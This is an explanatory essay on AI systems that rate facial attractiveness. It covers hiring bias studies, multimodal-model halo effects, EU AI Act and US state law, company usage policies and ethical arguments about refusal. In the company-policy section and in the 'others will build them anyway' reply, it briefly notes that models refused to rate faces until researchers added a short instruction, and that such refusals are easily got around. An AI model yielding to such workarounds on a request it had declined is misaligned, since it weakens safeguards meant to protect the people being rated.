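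Other companies continued to assess applicants from video. In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster BR tested software from the Munich company Retorio that estimated the Big Five personality traits. They had an actress give the same answers each time, and found that wearing glasses or a headscarf changed her scores, as did having a bookshelf in the background. There seems to be no documented case of an employer choosing staff by an explicit attractiveness score, but an applicant's looks can still affect the results of software like this.

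*Lookism*, the unequal treatment of people because of their looks, is well documented among humans, and any automated preference would add to it. In *Beauty and the Labor Market* (1994), Daniel Hamermesh and Jeff Biddle used American and Canadian surveys in which interviewers had rated people's looks. Plain people earned 5% to 10% less than average-looking people with similar education and experience, and good-looking people earned somewhat more than average-looking people. Guenzel and colleagues estimated a smaller earnings gap for male MBA graduates, roughly 4% between the most and least attractive fifths.

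Surveys can't show that looks caused these gaps, because attractive people might also be healthier or more confident. Experimenters avoid this problem by attaching different photographs to the same application. Hosoda, Stone-Romero and Coats (2003) did a meta-analysis of such experiments and found that attractive people did better by 0.37 standard deviations on average. If assessments follow a bell curve, the more attractive of two equally qualified applicants would get the better assessment about 60% of the time.

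A model could make this worse even if it were no more biased than a typical recruiter, though this is conjecture. Recruiters have different tastes, so an applicant whose face doesn't appeal to one may appeal to the next. Based on the earlier figures for individual raters, two people choosing the more attractive of two random faces would agree about 61% of the time. If many employers used the same model, it would score faces by the same average taste for all of them, and the same applicants would be at a disadvantage with all of them.

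### Bias without a beauty score

Such bias is now more likely to come from a general-purpose multimodal model that is given an applicant's photograph while answering some other question. Psychologists have long studied the *halo effect*, in which people credit attractive strangers with unrelated virtues such as intelligence. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven openly available multimodal models show the same effect.

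The researchers used photographs of 462 people in identical clothes, with neutral expressions and plain backgrounds, and a second version of each photograph altered with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. Human raters had found 96.1% of the people more attractive with the filter and nobody less attractive. The researchers showed the models one picture at a time and made them choose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure", with no neutral option. They asked each question 12 times per picture, varying the order of the options, and compared the answers for the filtered and unfiltered versions.

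| Kind of choice | Example | Number of choices | Share in which the filter made a detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad trait | Trustworthy or untrustworthy | 33 | 92.6% |
| Jobs that differ in how much looks matter | Model or makeup artist | 8 | 91.1% |
| Jobs stereotyped by race | Cleaner or security guard | 12 | 79.8% |
| Jobs stereotyped by gender | Doctor or nurse | 19 | 73.7% |
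| All, including 19 others | | 91 | 83.8% |

The shares in the table are averages across the seven models. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 86.2% overall and 94.8% for good and bad traits, but the individual models' results average to the shares in the table. Of the roughly 214 detectable differences in good and bad traits, all but four favoured the filtered picture.

These percentages show only how often the filter had an effect, and the paper lists the size of each effect in an appendix. With 462 pictures in each set, the test can detect a difference so small that a random filtered picture would do better than a random unfiltered one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the filter had no effect. A bias that small would rarely change a decision about one applicant, but it could matter to an employer screening many thousands.

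Gulati and colleagues mention that beauty filters also make people look younger and make faces from different racial groups more alike, so some of the models' responses may have been to apparent age rather than attractiveness. They tested models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading commercial systems, because the licences for the photographs didn't allow sending them to companies such as OpenAI. The models also had to choose between "confident" and "insecure" from a face alone. Adding a CV would make this a better test of hiring, and might reduce the filter's effect on the models' choices.

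The filter seems to affect women more than men. In all seven models, it made a larger difference to answers about women, as it had in an earlier study with human raters. The effect was weaker for Asian and Black people than for other groups. In five of the models, the filter also strengthened gender bias, which appeared in the job questions as a tendency to match men's faces with jobs stereotyped as male.

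Image generators can build the same associations into new pictures. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 13,200 faces from prompts such as "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". Some prompts included a word from one of five pairs of opposites, such as attractive and unattractive, and others included no such word. The researchers generated 200 pictures for each combination of word, race and gender. They then used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to convert each picture into a list of 512 numbers, averaged the lists for each group, and measured the distances between the averages.

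For Asian and Black women, faces generated as happy, sociable, trustworthy or intelligent were closer to the "attractive" faces, and those generated from the opposite words were closer to the "unattractive" ones. The pattern was weaker among men and inconsistent for white women, whose "positive" faces were sometimes closer to the "unattractive" ones. In every group, faces generated without a descriptive word tended to be closer to the "unattractive" faces.

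These distances are hard to interpret. If the generator draws both attractive and sociable women smiling, the two groups will be close together because of the smiles. CLIP may also have added its own associations, as Doh and colleagues note. They call the study preliminary, and no people rated the pictures.

Their other experiment measured errors in software that classifies people's gender. InsightFace recognised 94.6% of the "attractive" women as female but only 73.0% of the "unattractive" ones. DeepFace recognised just 11.7% of the "unhappy" women, while a third program, FairFace, was above 90% on every group. The "unattractive" women tended to look older and, especially if they were Asian, to have no makeup, and earlier research suggests that gender classifiers rely on makeup. An identity system that checks gender could therefore make more errors on women without makeup. But all of these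 women were artificial, and the "correct" gender was just the one named in the request to the image generator. Some of the errors may have occurred because the generator drew an ambiguous face when asked for an unhappy woman.

### Rating somebody else

A website that accepts photographs usually can't tell whether users are uploading pictures of themselves. Branley-Bell warns that an abusive partner could use a low score to put someone down. Researchers have documented other ways people use technology to monitor, harass and control their partners, but according to The Korea Times, there is no direct academic evidence yet that anyone uses beauty scores for coercive control.

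People have ranked others' photographs without their permission. In 2003 Mark Zuckerberg, then a student at Harvard, copied pictures of other students from university websites and built Facemash, which showed visitors two at a time and asked who was more attractive. The *Harvard Crimson* reported that 450 people cast at least 22,000 votes before he took it down. Facemash needed hundreds of voters, but one person with a face-rating model could rank a whole class in minutes and tell everyone that a computer had done it. Advice about using face-rating apps sensibly wouldn't protect the students, because they wouldn't be the ones using them.

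### People who want a rating

Someone picking a photo for a dating site or a job application could benefit from other people's feedback, as Photofeeler's users hope to. In *Choosing Face*, White, Sutherland and Burton (2017) had people choose profile pictures from photographs of themselves, and had strangers choose from the same photographs. The strangers' choices made a better impression on other people.

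Software can offer the same service without exposing the picture to a crowd of strangers, and its scores may be kinder. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges* that commercial chatbots tend to give higher scores than human raters do. A generous score might reassure an anxious user or encourage them to keep asking, but nobody seems to have tested which.

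These users need a comparison between pictures of one person, which doesn't require a score for the person's face. A service could tell a woman that people would probably prefer her second photograph to her first, without telling her where she ranks among other women. It is less clear how well current models can do this, because most of their accuracy figures come from comparing different people.

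## What do laws and company rules forbid?

Few laws mention attractiveness, so what a company may do with a model that sorts photographs of faces into "attractive" and "not attractive" depends mostly on the setting and on how each law defines terms such as "biometric data". The company might sell the model to employers, build it into a dating app, use it as a hidden signal for ranking videos, or offer it to teenagers who want to rate themselves.

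### What the EU bans outright

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. The bans, listed in Article 5, have applied since February 2025.

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans *biometric categorisation* systems, which sort people by data about their bodies or behaviour, if they do so to infer someone's "race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs", or their "sex life or sexual orientation". Neither attractiveness nor personality is on the list. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat the list as complete. For example, they allow a system that sorts people by skin or eye colour, but not one that is claimed to deduce race from a voice.

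Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans using AI to infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Commission, this includes recruitment. The Act's examples of emotions are "happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement". The list is open-ended, but attractiveness and personality seem to fall outside the ban, because attractiveness is the observer's response and personality is a lasting disposition. A tool that called an applicant "enthusiastic" because of her expression would be more likely to fall under the ban, since the Commission warns developers against evading it by relabelling emotions as attitudes.

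Article 5 of the AI Act bars employers in the EU from using software to infer from an applicant's face whether she is happy, but it has no equivalent rule against inferring whether she is attractive.

Two other bans are more relevant to judgments of character. Article 5(1)(d) forbids predicting from profiling or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime, which should rule out using a "criminal face" classifier on its own. Article 5(1)(c) forbids *social scoring*, in which an evaluation of people's behaviour or personal characteristics over time leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated setting. A single rating of one photograph fits this description poorly. A score that a platform kept for each user and updated with every video would fit better, although the ban was clearly written with other systems in mind.

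The Act also bans scraping faces indiscriminately from the web to build face-recognition databases. The Commission exempts scraping to train image generators because they don't recognise real people, and the same reasoning would exempt a beauty-score model. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices and Compliance Guide 2026* describes them as covering non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

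The Commission's guidelines don't bind anyone. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### When a hiring tool is high-risk

The AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this broadly, to include any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential. Software qualifies if it "appreciably influences" the process, for example by moving some applicants up a shortlist, even if it doesn't make the decision.

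The Act exempts some systems that do minor tasks, such as converting file formats, but never one that profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person using personal data, so an attractiveness score for applicants would almost certainly count. The draft also covers platforms that rank self-employed people for customers. A website that ranked good-looking cleaners or tutors higher would be running a high-risk system, even though it didn't employ them.

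High-risk systems are legal if their developers and users meet certain duties, which include managing risks, checking the training data and providing for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the duties for hiring software to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026 (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*).

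### Is a beauty score biometric data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to biometric data when an organisation uses it to identify a particular person. The European Commission points out that the AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition. The same measurements of a face can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

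The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, discusses a shop with a camera in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019). A system that only guesses customers' age and gender to choose an advertisement isn't processing biometric data, but one that stores templates to recognise returning customers is, Pinsent Masons reports. By this reasoning, a one-off attractiveness score falls outside the special protection for biometric data. A dating app that also used face recognition to check its users' identity would need to meet the stricter rules for that step.

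An attractiveness score is personal data under the GDPR, even though it is an opinion. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A company that scores faces therefore needs a legal basis, must tell people, and must normally give them their scores on request. The GDPR also restricts letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A firm could face the same argument if its attractiveness scores effectively determined who got an interview.

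Illinois has the best-known American law on the subject, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Companies need written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. In 2024 a federal judge in Illinois declined to dismiss a lawsuit that job applicants brought under this law against HireVue, a video-interview company. But in *Zellmer v. Meta*, also in 2024, a federal appeals court held that the law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. A developer whose model measured faces only to rate them would probably rely on that ruling.

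### American rules on automated hiring

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on protected grounds such as sex, race or age. Employers must also tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and an older Illinois law requires them to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Looks are not a protected ground there, so an applicant rejected by an attractiveness classifier would have to show that it disadvantaged a protected group, such as older people.

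New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool passed only applicants it labelled attractive, and its rates matched the labels in CelebA's training set (67.91% for women and 27.93% for men). Then

impact ratio for men = 27.93 / 67.91 = 0.41

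American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum, and the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A developer could use fairness methods tested on CelebA to equalise the rates for women and men, and the tool would look fair while still rejecting plain applicants of both sexes.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement in May. The new law no longer requires companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*,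 2026).

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires an employer to tell applicants if software will materially influence its decision. After rejecting an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. Applicants can then correct inaccurate personal data and request a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". They have no right to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so an applicant could fix a wrong graduation date but not a low attractiveness score.

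### Places that protect people's looks

Some jurisdictions explicitly ban discrimination based on appearance. France added physical appearance to the protected grounds in its labour code in 2001, so an employer there can't reject someone for being unattractive, whether a recruiter or a predictive model made the judgment. Under the French penal code, refusing someone a job or a service because of their appearance can bring up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000.

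The District of Columbia has protected "personal appearance" since the 1970s, including bodily characteristics, dress and grooming. Businesses may still set reasonable standards if they apply them to everyone. Michigan and New York City protect only height and weight, which an employer can measure directly.

These laws seem well suited to a hiring tool that scores attractiveness, but no well-known court case has applied one to software, perhaps partly because applicants rarely learn what a tool measured. Explicit scores would make such a case easier to prove, because a stored field called "beauty" would be direct evidence, whereas someone rejected by a human recruiter has to infer that looks played a part. A general-purpose model that favoured attractive applicants without being asked to rate them would leave no such field.

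### What companies forbid

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features of its face-analysis service that inferred emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until June 2023. Microsoft's reasons included privacy, the lack of agreement about what "emotion" means, and the risk of discrimination. Most of the traits these features inferred are easier to check than attractiveness.

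Other companies did not follow. Tencent Cloud and Alibaba Cloud describe beauty scores in their documentation. Megvii, another Chinese company, has offered two scores for each face in its Face++ service, one meant to represent men's opinions and the other women's.

The makers of general-purpose models restrict how customers use them. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data, and shaming minors for their appearance. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent. Google's policy of December 2024 requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment. OpenAI's wording comes closest to covering an attractiveness score, but none of these policies specifically forbids rating an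 adult's looks.

The models do things that the strictest reading of these policies would forbid. Models from all three companies rated faces for Grandas and colleagues, though some refused until the researchers added a short instruction. Such refusals might discourage a curious user, but a developer could easily get around them.

Such policies can also affect a company's legal position. Colorado's new law exempts a chat assistant if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. A recruiter who pasted applicants' photographs into one would presumably lose the exemption, having intended that use, but the company that made the assistant would have a good defence.

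### What remains legal in each setting

**Hiring.** Where the law doesn't protect appearance, an employer can prefer attractive applicants unless this amounts to discrimination on another ground. From December 2027, the EU's high-risk duties will make attractiveness scores more visible to regulators, but they include no rule that looks are irrelevant to a job. Until then, applicants' main protections in the EU are the GDPR and ordinary equality law.

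**Dating.** A dating app that shows less attractive users to fewer people is not high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission limits high-risk biometric categorisation to sensitive traits such as ethnic origin and health, and its draft excludes even age and gender. Colorado's law doesn't cover dating. French law might stop an app from refusing members because of their looks, but it is much less clear that ranking them low in other users' results counts as refusing a service.

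**Hidden ranking.** Article 50(3) of the AI Act, which companies could easily overlook, requires anyone using a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it. The rule isn't limited to sensitive traits, and it has applied since August 2026. Of the Act's transparency duties, the Digital Omnibus delayed only the one on marking AI-generated content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

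A model that sorts users into "attractive" and "not attractive" seems to fit the definition. A model that gives scores from 0 to 100 fits less clearly, because it assigns no category until someone chooses a cut-off. The platform might also argue that the score is ancillary to its service. The European Commission accepts that argument for photo filters on social networks, but rejects it for software that guesses users' politics from their pictures to target messages, because the service doesn't technically need the software. The same reasoning seems to apply to a beauty score, which isn't technically needed to rank videos.

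The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendations, but a platform could claim that attractiveness was a minor one. Colorado's law excludes product recommendations, search and content moderation. Even in the EU, a disclosure rule does little if nobody outside a company can find out that it scores people's attractiveness.

**Self-rating by teenagers.** Emotion recognition is high-risk in the EU even when only the user sees the result. The Commission's draft gives the example of a smartwatch that tells its wearer what mood they are in. An app that told a 14-year-old boy he looked sad would therefore be high-risk, but an app that rated his attractiveness as a 4 would not.

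Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, if they distort people's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An app that gave teenagers low scores and then sold them severe diets might qualify. A regulator would have to show that the harm was likely, and nobody has directly tested whether the scores cause it.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. In May 2023 it issued a policy statement warning companies not to make unsupported claims about the accuracy or fairness of biometric technology. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its face-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. An app that called its ratings "objective", or promised to make subscribers "top-tier attractive" in 90 days, could have trouble producing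 evidence. An app could avoid that problem by accurately describing its score as the predicted opinion of 60 strangers, and could still show the score to a 14-year-old.

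## Should such systems be refused?

The law leaves most uses of face-rating models to the judgment of the researchers and companies involved. Many critics think they should refuse, but refusing can mean several things. A university group that is assembling a face dataset and considering a column called Attractive could refuse to

- collect the label;
- train a model to predict it;
- publish the model;
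- deploy the model, by letting it score people outside research.

A good argument against one of these decisions may not apply to the others. Hönekopp collected ratings to study taste, which required no model. Kolling and colleagues trained classifiers but didn't want anyone to infer people's attractiveness without consent. Some of the decisions are also harder to undo. A company can switch off a deployed model, but it can't recall labels or a model that other people have downloaded.

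General-purpose multimodal models can rate faces even if their developers never set out to build a beauty-score model. For these models, refusal would mean training them to decline such requests.

### Is there anything to get right?

Some critics object that an attractiveness score can't be true. Their validity argument runs:

- People should build a rating system only if there is a fact about the person for it to get right.
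- No fact about a person makes an attractiveness rating right.
- Therefore nobody should build a system that rates attractiveness.

Grandas and colleagues agree that attractiveness "does not exist in the physical world, but in the minds of observers". Still, what observers think is a matter of fact. A streaming service can predict how its customers will rate a film without knowing whether the film is good.

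The argument is therefore a reason to reject scores presented as facts about a person, but not predictions of what a named group of raters would say. It is also no reason to stop collecting ratings, which accurately record what raters answered. It does count against most uses in hiring, because employers learn little about who will do a job well from strangers' opinions of applicants' faces.

The case against predicting character from faces is different, because predictions about character can be right or wrong. Existing models predict it poorly, which is a good reason not to use those models now, but that reason would weaken if models improved.

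### Is ranking people by looks wrong in itself?

The dignity argument would apply even to a perfect model:

- It wrongs people to treat them as worth less because of their looks.
- Ranking people by their looks treats some of them as worth less.
- Therefore the ranking wrongs them, even if it is accurate.

More accurate rankings wouldn't have made Facemash, the site where Harvard students compared their classmates' photographs, kinder to the students ranked lowest. But ranking people doesn't always involve treating some of them as worth less. A psychologist can record that a volunteer's photograph received an average attractiveness rating of 3.4 without thinking less of the volunteer.

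The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's theory of discrimination, which Gentzel applied to facial software in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, offers a way to separate these cases. Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which requires both expressing disregard for their equal worth and having the power to put them down. A pedestrian who spits at a homeless man demeans him, but an employee who spits at her boss is only disrespectful, because she lacks that power. Hellman also holds that singling out a group is more likely to be demeaning if the group has long suffered mistreatment.

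By this test, an employer who ranks applicants by their looks probably demeans those ranked lowest, and a platform that hides unattractive users probably demeans them too. An adult who compares two pictures of herself doesn't demean anyone. Hellman thinks that whether treatment is demeaning is an objective matter, so the employer could still be wrong to score applicants who agreed to it.

Gentzel uses this theory in the Liberal Argument Against Facial Discrimination. Its target is software that claims to predict character from facial structure, such as that of the Israeli company Faception, which advertises classifiers for terrorists and professional poker players. The argument has six steps:

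1. Equal treatment before the law is essential to classical liberalism.
2. Unjustified discrimination by a government is incompatible with equal treatment before the law.
3. Such discrimination is therefore incompatible with classical liberalism.
4. Government use of this software could lead to unjustified discrimination.
5. Government use could therefore be incompatible with equal treatment before the law.
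6. It could therefore be incompatible with classical liberalism.

Gentzel largely assumes the principles about liberalism and argues mainly that government use could lead to unjustified discrimination. Gentzel imagines one world in which police use software to find people with a "murder-face" and watch them from childhood, and another in which they do the same to people of one race. Gentzel argues that both policies are arbitrary because they rest on a statistical link. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Gentzel holds that a government may treat people differently only if there is a causally relevant difference between them, and neither a face nor a race causes anyone to commit murder.

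Gentzel argues that Faception has only weak evidence that the same genes shape both faces and behaviour: a twin study of well-being, research on mice and the ancient Chinese practice of face mapping. Even if the link were real, the policy could demean people by marking them as morally inferior before they had done anything.

Gentzel's argument shows only that government use of the software *could* conflict with liberal values. The same is true of many police powers, which people usually restrict rather than abolish. Gentzel accepts that the argument doesn't show the software to be immoral in itself, and proposes safeguards.

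The argument extends to attractiveness only where governments act on it. Gentzel's one example is research in which defendants with attractive faces received more lenient sentences for the same crimes. A court that used software with this bias would discriminate arbitrarily, since a defendant's looks have nothing to do with the crime. Equality before the law doesn't bind employers and dating apps in the same way, although the tests of arbitrary and demeaning treatment can apply to them. Choosing an accountant by looks would be arbitrary, but choosing a fashion model or a date that way would not, because looks are relevant to those choices.

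### Would the uses do more harm than good?

The consequences argument depends more heavily on evidence:

- Nobody should release a technology whose foreseeable uses are mostly harmful.
- The foreseeable uses of attractiveness models are mostly harmful.
- Therefore nobody should release one.

"Mostly" should refer to the amount of harm and good rather than the number of uses, because one app with millions of teenage users could do more harm than a hundred research projects do good. The evidence is stronger for discrimination based on looks in hiring than for harm to people who see their own scores, so the case for refusal is stronger for hiring tools than for photo-comparison apps used by adults.

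Where the evidence is thin, it matters whether a decision can be reversed. A company could offer adults a private tool for comparing their own photographs, study its effects and withdraw it if it did harm, but a researcher can't withdraw a model after publishing it. This is a stronger reason for not publishing a model than for never training one.

The question of refusal can also apply to collecting labels. CelebA's makers may not have expected its list of attributes to spread to software for detecting fake faces. Anyone who adds an "Attractive" label to a dataset today can foresee that others will copy it, and should have a use in mind that justifies the risk.

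### Does a number make a prejudice look scientific?

According to the legitimation argument, scores can do harm by changing what people believe:

- People give a number from a computer more authority than one person's opinion.
- Attractiveness scores reproduce raters' prejudices, for example about age.
- Therefore publishing the scores gives those prejudices authority they don't deserve.

Researchers, too, can mistake impressions of people for their actual traits. *Automated Inference on Sociopsychological Impressions of Attractive Female Faces* (2016), a sequel to Wu and Zhang's work on "criminal" faces, applied machine learning to attractive women's faces labelled by the impressions they make. The paper presents the results as support for the belief that "facial appearances are symptoms of innate traits", but the labels recorded only impressions of the women.

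How much authority people give to a beauty score is still mostly conjecture. Researchers can also use such numbers to expose prejudice. Park and He used CelebA's labels to show that signs of ageing lowered women's chances of being marked attractive more than men's. The case for refusal does not apply to such research if it presents the labels as opinions. Disclosing where a score came from may not be enough, since the FaceAnalysis website mentions its 60 raters and still promises a "more objective" result.

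### The case for abolition

The broadest call for refusal comes from Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, an article in an American law journal. They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer, or create hierarchies of, people's body composition, protected class status (such as race or gender), perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes based on their physical or behavioural characteristics.

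Attractiveness isn't on Stark and Hutson's list. CelebA's Chubby label clearly describes body composition and its Male label describes a protected class, but Attractive fits only if it counts as part of perceived character or as a forecast of social success. Stark and Hutson probably mean to include it, because their examples include dating companies that work out which facial features a user finds attractive and then search for people who have them.

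They go further and call even software that only detects faces crudely physiognomic, because it judges whether something counts as a face. They expect critics to say they lump benign technologies together with harmful ones. They accept this criticism and reply that many common technologies do rely on physiognomic principles. But if the category includes a camera's face-detecting autofocus, calling a beauty score physiognomic isn't enough to show what is wrong with it.

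Stark and Hutson base much of their case on the history of phrenology, the practice of reading character from the skull. Drawing on the legal scholar Pierre Schlag's account, they argue that its followers mistook their own categories for facts of nature, built an elaborate literature on them and defended the results as useful. In the 1870s the American phrenologist Lorenzo Fowler recommended it for choosing servants and spouses. Stark and Hutson see the same pattern in software for hiring and matchmaking.

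They want lawmakers to ban physiognomic AI. One proposal would declare it inherently unfair and deceptive under consumer protection law, so that regulators wouldn't have to disprove each product's claims. They also want biometric privacy law to ban it, and want it banned in places open to the public, such as hotels and theatres. They reject consent forms and human review as substitutes for a ban, arguing that if phrenologists with calipers were grading everyone's worth, supervising them wouldn't solve the problem.

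Their answers to three objections carry over to attractiveness to different degrees:

- **Better data would fix the errors.** Stark and Hutson reply that reliable judgments of character from appearance are impossible, and that trying to improve them would require more surveillance. "Impossible" is too strong, since some models predict personality slightly better than chance. For attractiveness the reply largely fails, because better data really does improve predictions of a panel's average.
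- **A ban would stifle innovation.** They answer that some innovation is worth stifling and that phrenology was profitable too. This applies equally well to attractiveness, but only after someone has shown that the product is harmful.
- **Software could correct human bias or help disabled people.** They compare using physiognomic AI to remove bias with using guns to disarm people, and point out that phrenologists also thought they were making justice fairer. This is a good warning about hiring tools that promise objectivity. It is a poor objection to an auditor who measures attractiveness to find out whether a recruiter favours it.

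Their argument that the software is inaccurate is therefore weaker for attractiveness than for character, but their argument that it is wrong to rank people by their bodies is about as strong for both.

### What the public thinks

*What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,745 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, chosen partly because such workers label many computer-vision datasets. Participants read about software that analysed portraits either to choose product advertisements for social media users or, along with other assessments, to judge job applicants. They then rated whether it was acceptable for the software to make eight inferences: gender, skin colour, glasses, emotional expression, intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability. The researchers also varied the wording between participants, for example asking whether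 an inference was "fair" or "reasonable", but this had little effect.

Attractiveness was not among the eight. Likability is the nearest, since it too depends on the observer.

In *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*, Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2022) asked 122 people with AI training, mostly graduate and doctoral students in Europe, the same questions and compared their answers with those of 122 laypeople from the earlier survey and 102 undergraduates. In the table, 1 means strong agreement that the inference is acceptable, 4 is neutral and 7 means strong disagreement.

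| Group | Inference | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,745 online workers | Skin colour | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| | Assertiveness | 4.69 | 4.89 |
| | Likability | 5.04 | 5.16 |
| | All eight | 3.85 | 4.41 |
| 122 people with AI training | All eight | 3.90 | 4.54 |
| 122 laypeople | All eight | 3.88 | 4.54 |
| 102 undergraduates | All eight | 4.06 | 4.71 |
| All groups | Attractiveness | not asked | not asked |

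People with AI training and the 122 laypeople did not differ significantly on any of the eight inferences. But each scenario had only about 60 people from each group, so the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point. Despite the paper's title, both groups leaned slightly toward agreement, on average, in the advertising scenario. Participants most strongly opposed inferences about character.

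Averages can also hide sharp disagreement. The published effect size for skin colour implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, larger than if answers were spread evenly across the scale, so many people must have strongly approved and many others strongly objected.

People would probably object to AI inferring attractiveness in hiring, but their views on its use in advertising are harder to predict. When participants in the larger survey rejected inferences about gender, skin colour, glasses or expression in hiring, about half of their reasons were that the information was irrelevant to the job, an objection that would also apply to attractiveness. When they rejected inferences about character, nearly three-quarters of their reasons were that AI can't tell such things from a face, but people might not say this about attractiveness.

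Some participants with AI training called likability subjective. One participant thought software could judge whether someone was likable "on average", which is how a beauty-score model treats attractiveness.

Among people who accepted inferences about character in hiring, 55% of the reasons they gave were that the trait mattered for the job. But a trait can matter for a job even if software can't detect it. Engelmann, in a doctoral dissertation that draws on these surveys, calls this kind of appeal to usefulness a "legitimacy pitfall". An employer who defends beauty scores because customers like attractive sales staff would be open to a similar criticism, since usefulness to the employer doesn't make the treatment fair.

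### Four replies to refusal

**Research on human bias needs ratings.** Hamermesh and Biddle could estimate how much less plain people earned only because interviewers had rated people's looks. Without such ratings, lookism would be suspected but not documented. Models also let researchers alter one feature of an artificial face and see how people's judgments change. These uses are convincing reasons not to reject all labels or all training. They don't justify scoring the public, and researchers can usually recruit volunteers who know what they are agreeing to.

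**Auditors need a way to measure attractiveness.** A hiring tool may favour good-looking applicants even if it has no field for attractiveness. New York's required audits would miss this because they don't cover looks. To detect this preference, an auditor has to know which applicants people find attractive. A ban on measuring looks could therefore protect employers who discriminate on that basis.

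Human raters can do much of this work. If 20 people each rate photographs of the same 1,000 applicants, at five seconds per photograph, the rating takes about 28 hours in total. If the tool passes 20% of applicants, comparing pass rates between the more attractive half and the less attractive half would detect a gap of seven percentage points about four times in five. With a model that could rate 100,000 applicants equally well, auditors could detect gaps of less than one point. But if the model had the same biases as the hiring tool, for example by giving low scores to older women, it could put the people the tool treats unfairly in the wrong half, so auditors would still need a human panel to check it.

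**Adults may choose to be rated.** People ask friends which photograph to use, pay stylists and enter beauty contests, so it would be paternalistic to stop an adult from getting a private opinion from software. This is a strong reply to the dignity argument, since nobody is ranking the user against her wishes. But her consent doesn't cover the people in the training photographs, and it doesn't justify misleading her about what the score means.

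**Others will build them anyway.** The Stanford Review's *What we fail to recognize about facial recognition*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, defends research by Michal Kosinski, who has used software to infer people's traits from their faces. It points out that companies and governments are already developing such tools. If careful researchers withdraw, the public may learn only from sellers what the tools can do. The argument is even stronger for attractiveness, where one more published model might change very little because Tencent already rents out beauty scores and chatbots give them to anyone who gets past a refusal.

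The reply that somebody else would do it anyway answers only the consequences argument. If ranking people without their agreement wrongs them, the fact that somebody else would have done it is no excuse. The reply also works better for publishing a model than for deploying one. If a researcher withholds a model, an app developer can use another, but if TikTok declines to rank its videos by people's looks, no competitor can do so on TikTok's feed. An employer's choice of hiring tool likewise makes a difference to that employer's applicants.

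### Conditions that defenders could accept

Three conditions would address much of the criticism while still allowing the uses that these replies defend. Whoever gives a score should name the group whose opinion it predicts. The people pictured, including those in the training data, should have agreed to be rated, and the raters should have agreed to take part. Nobody should use the scores to make decisions about third parties.

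| Use | Named raters | Consent | No decisions about third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of taste with volunteers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
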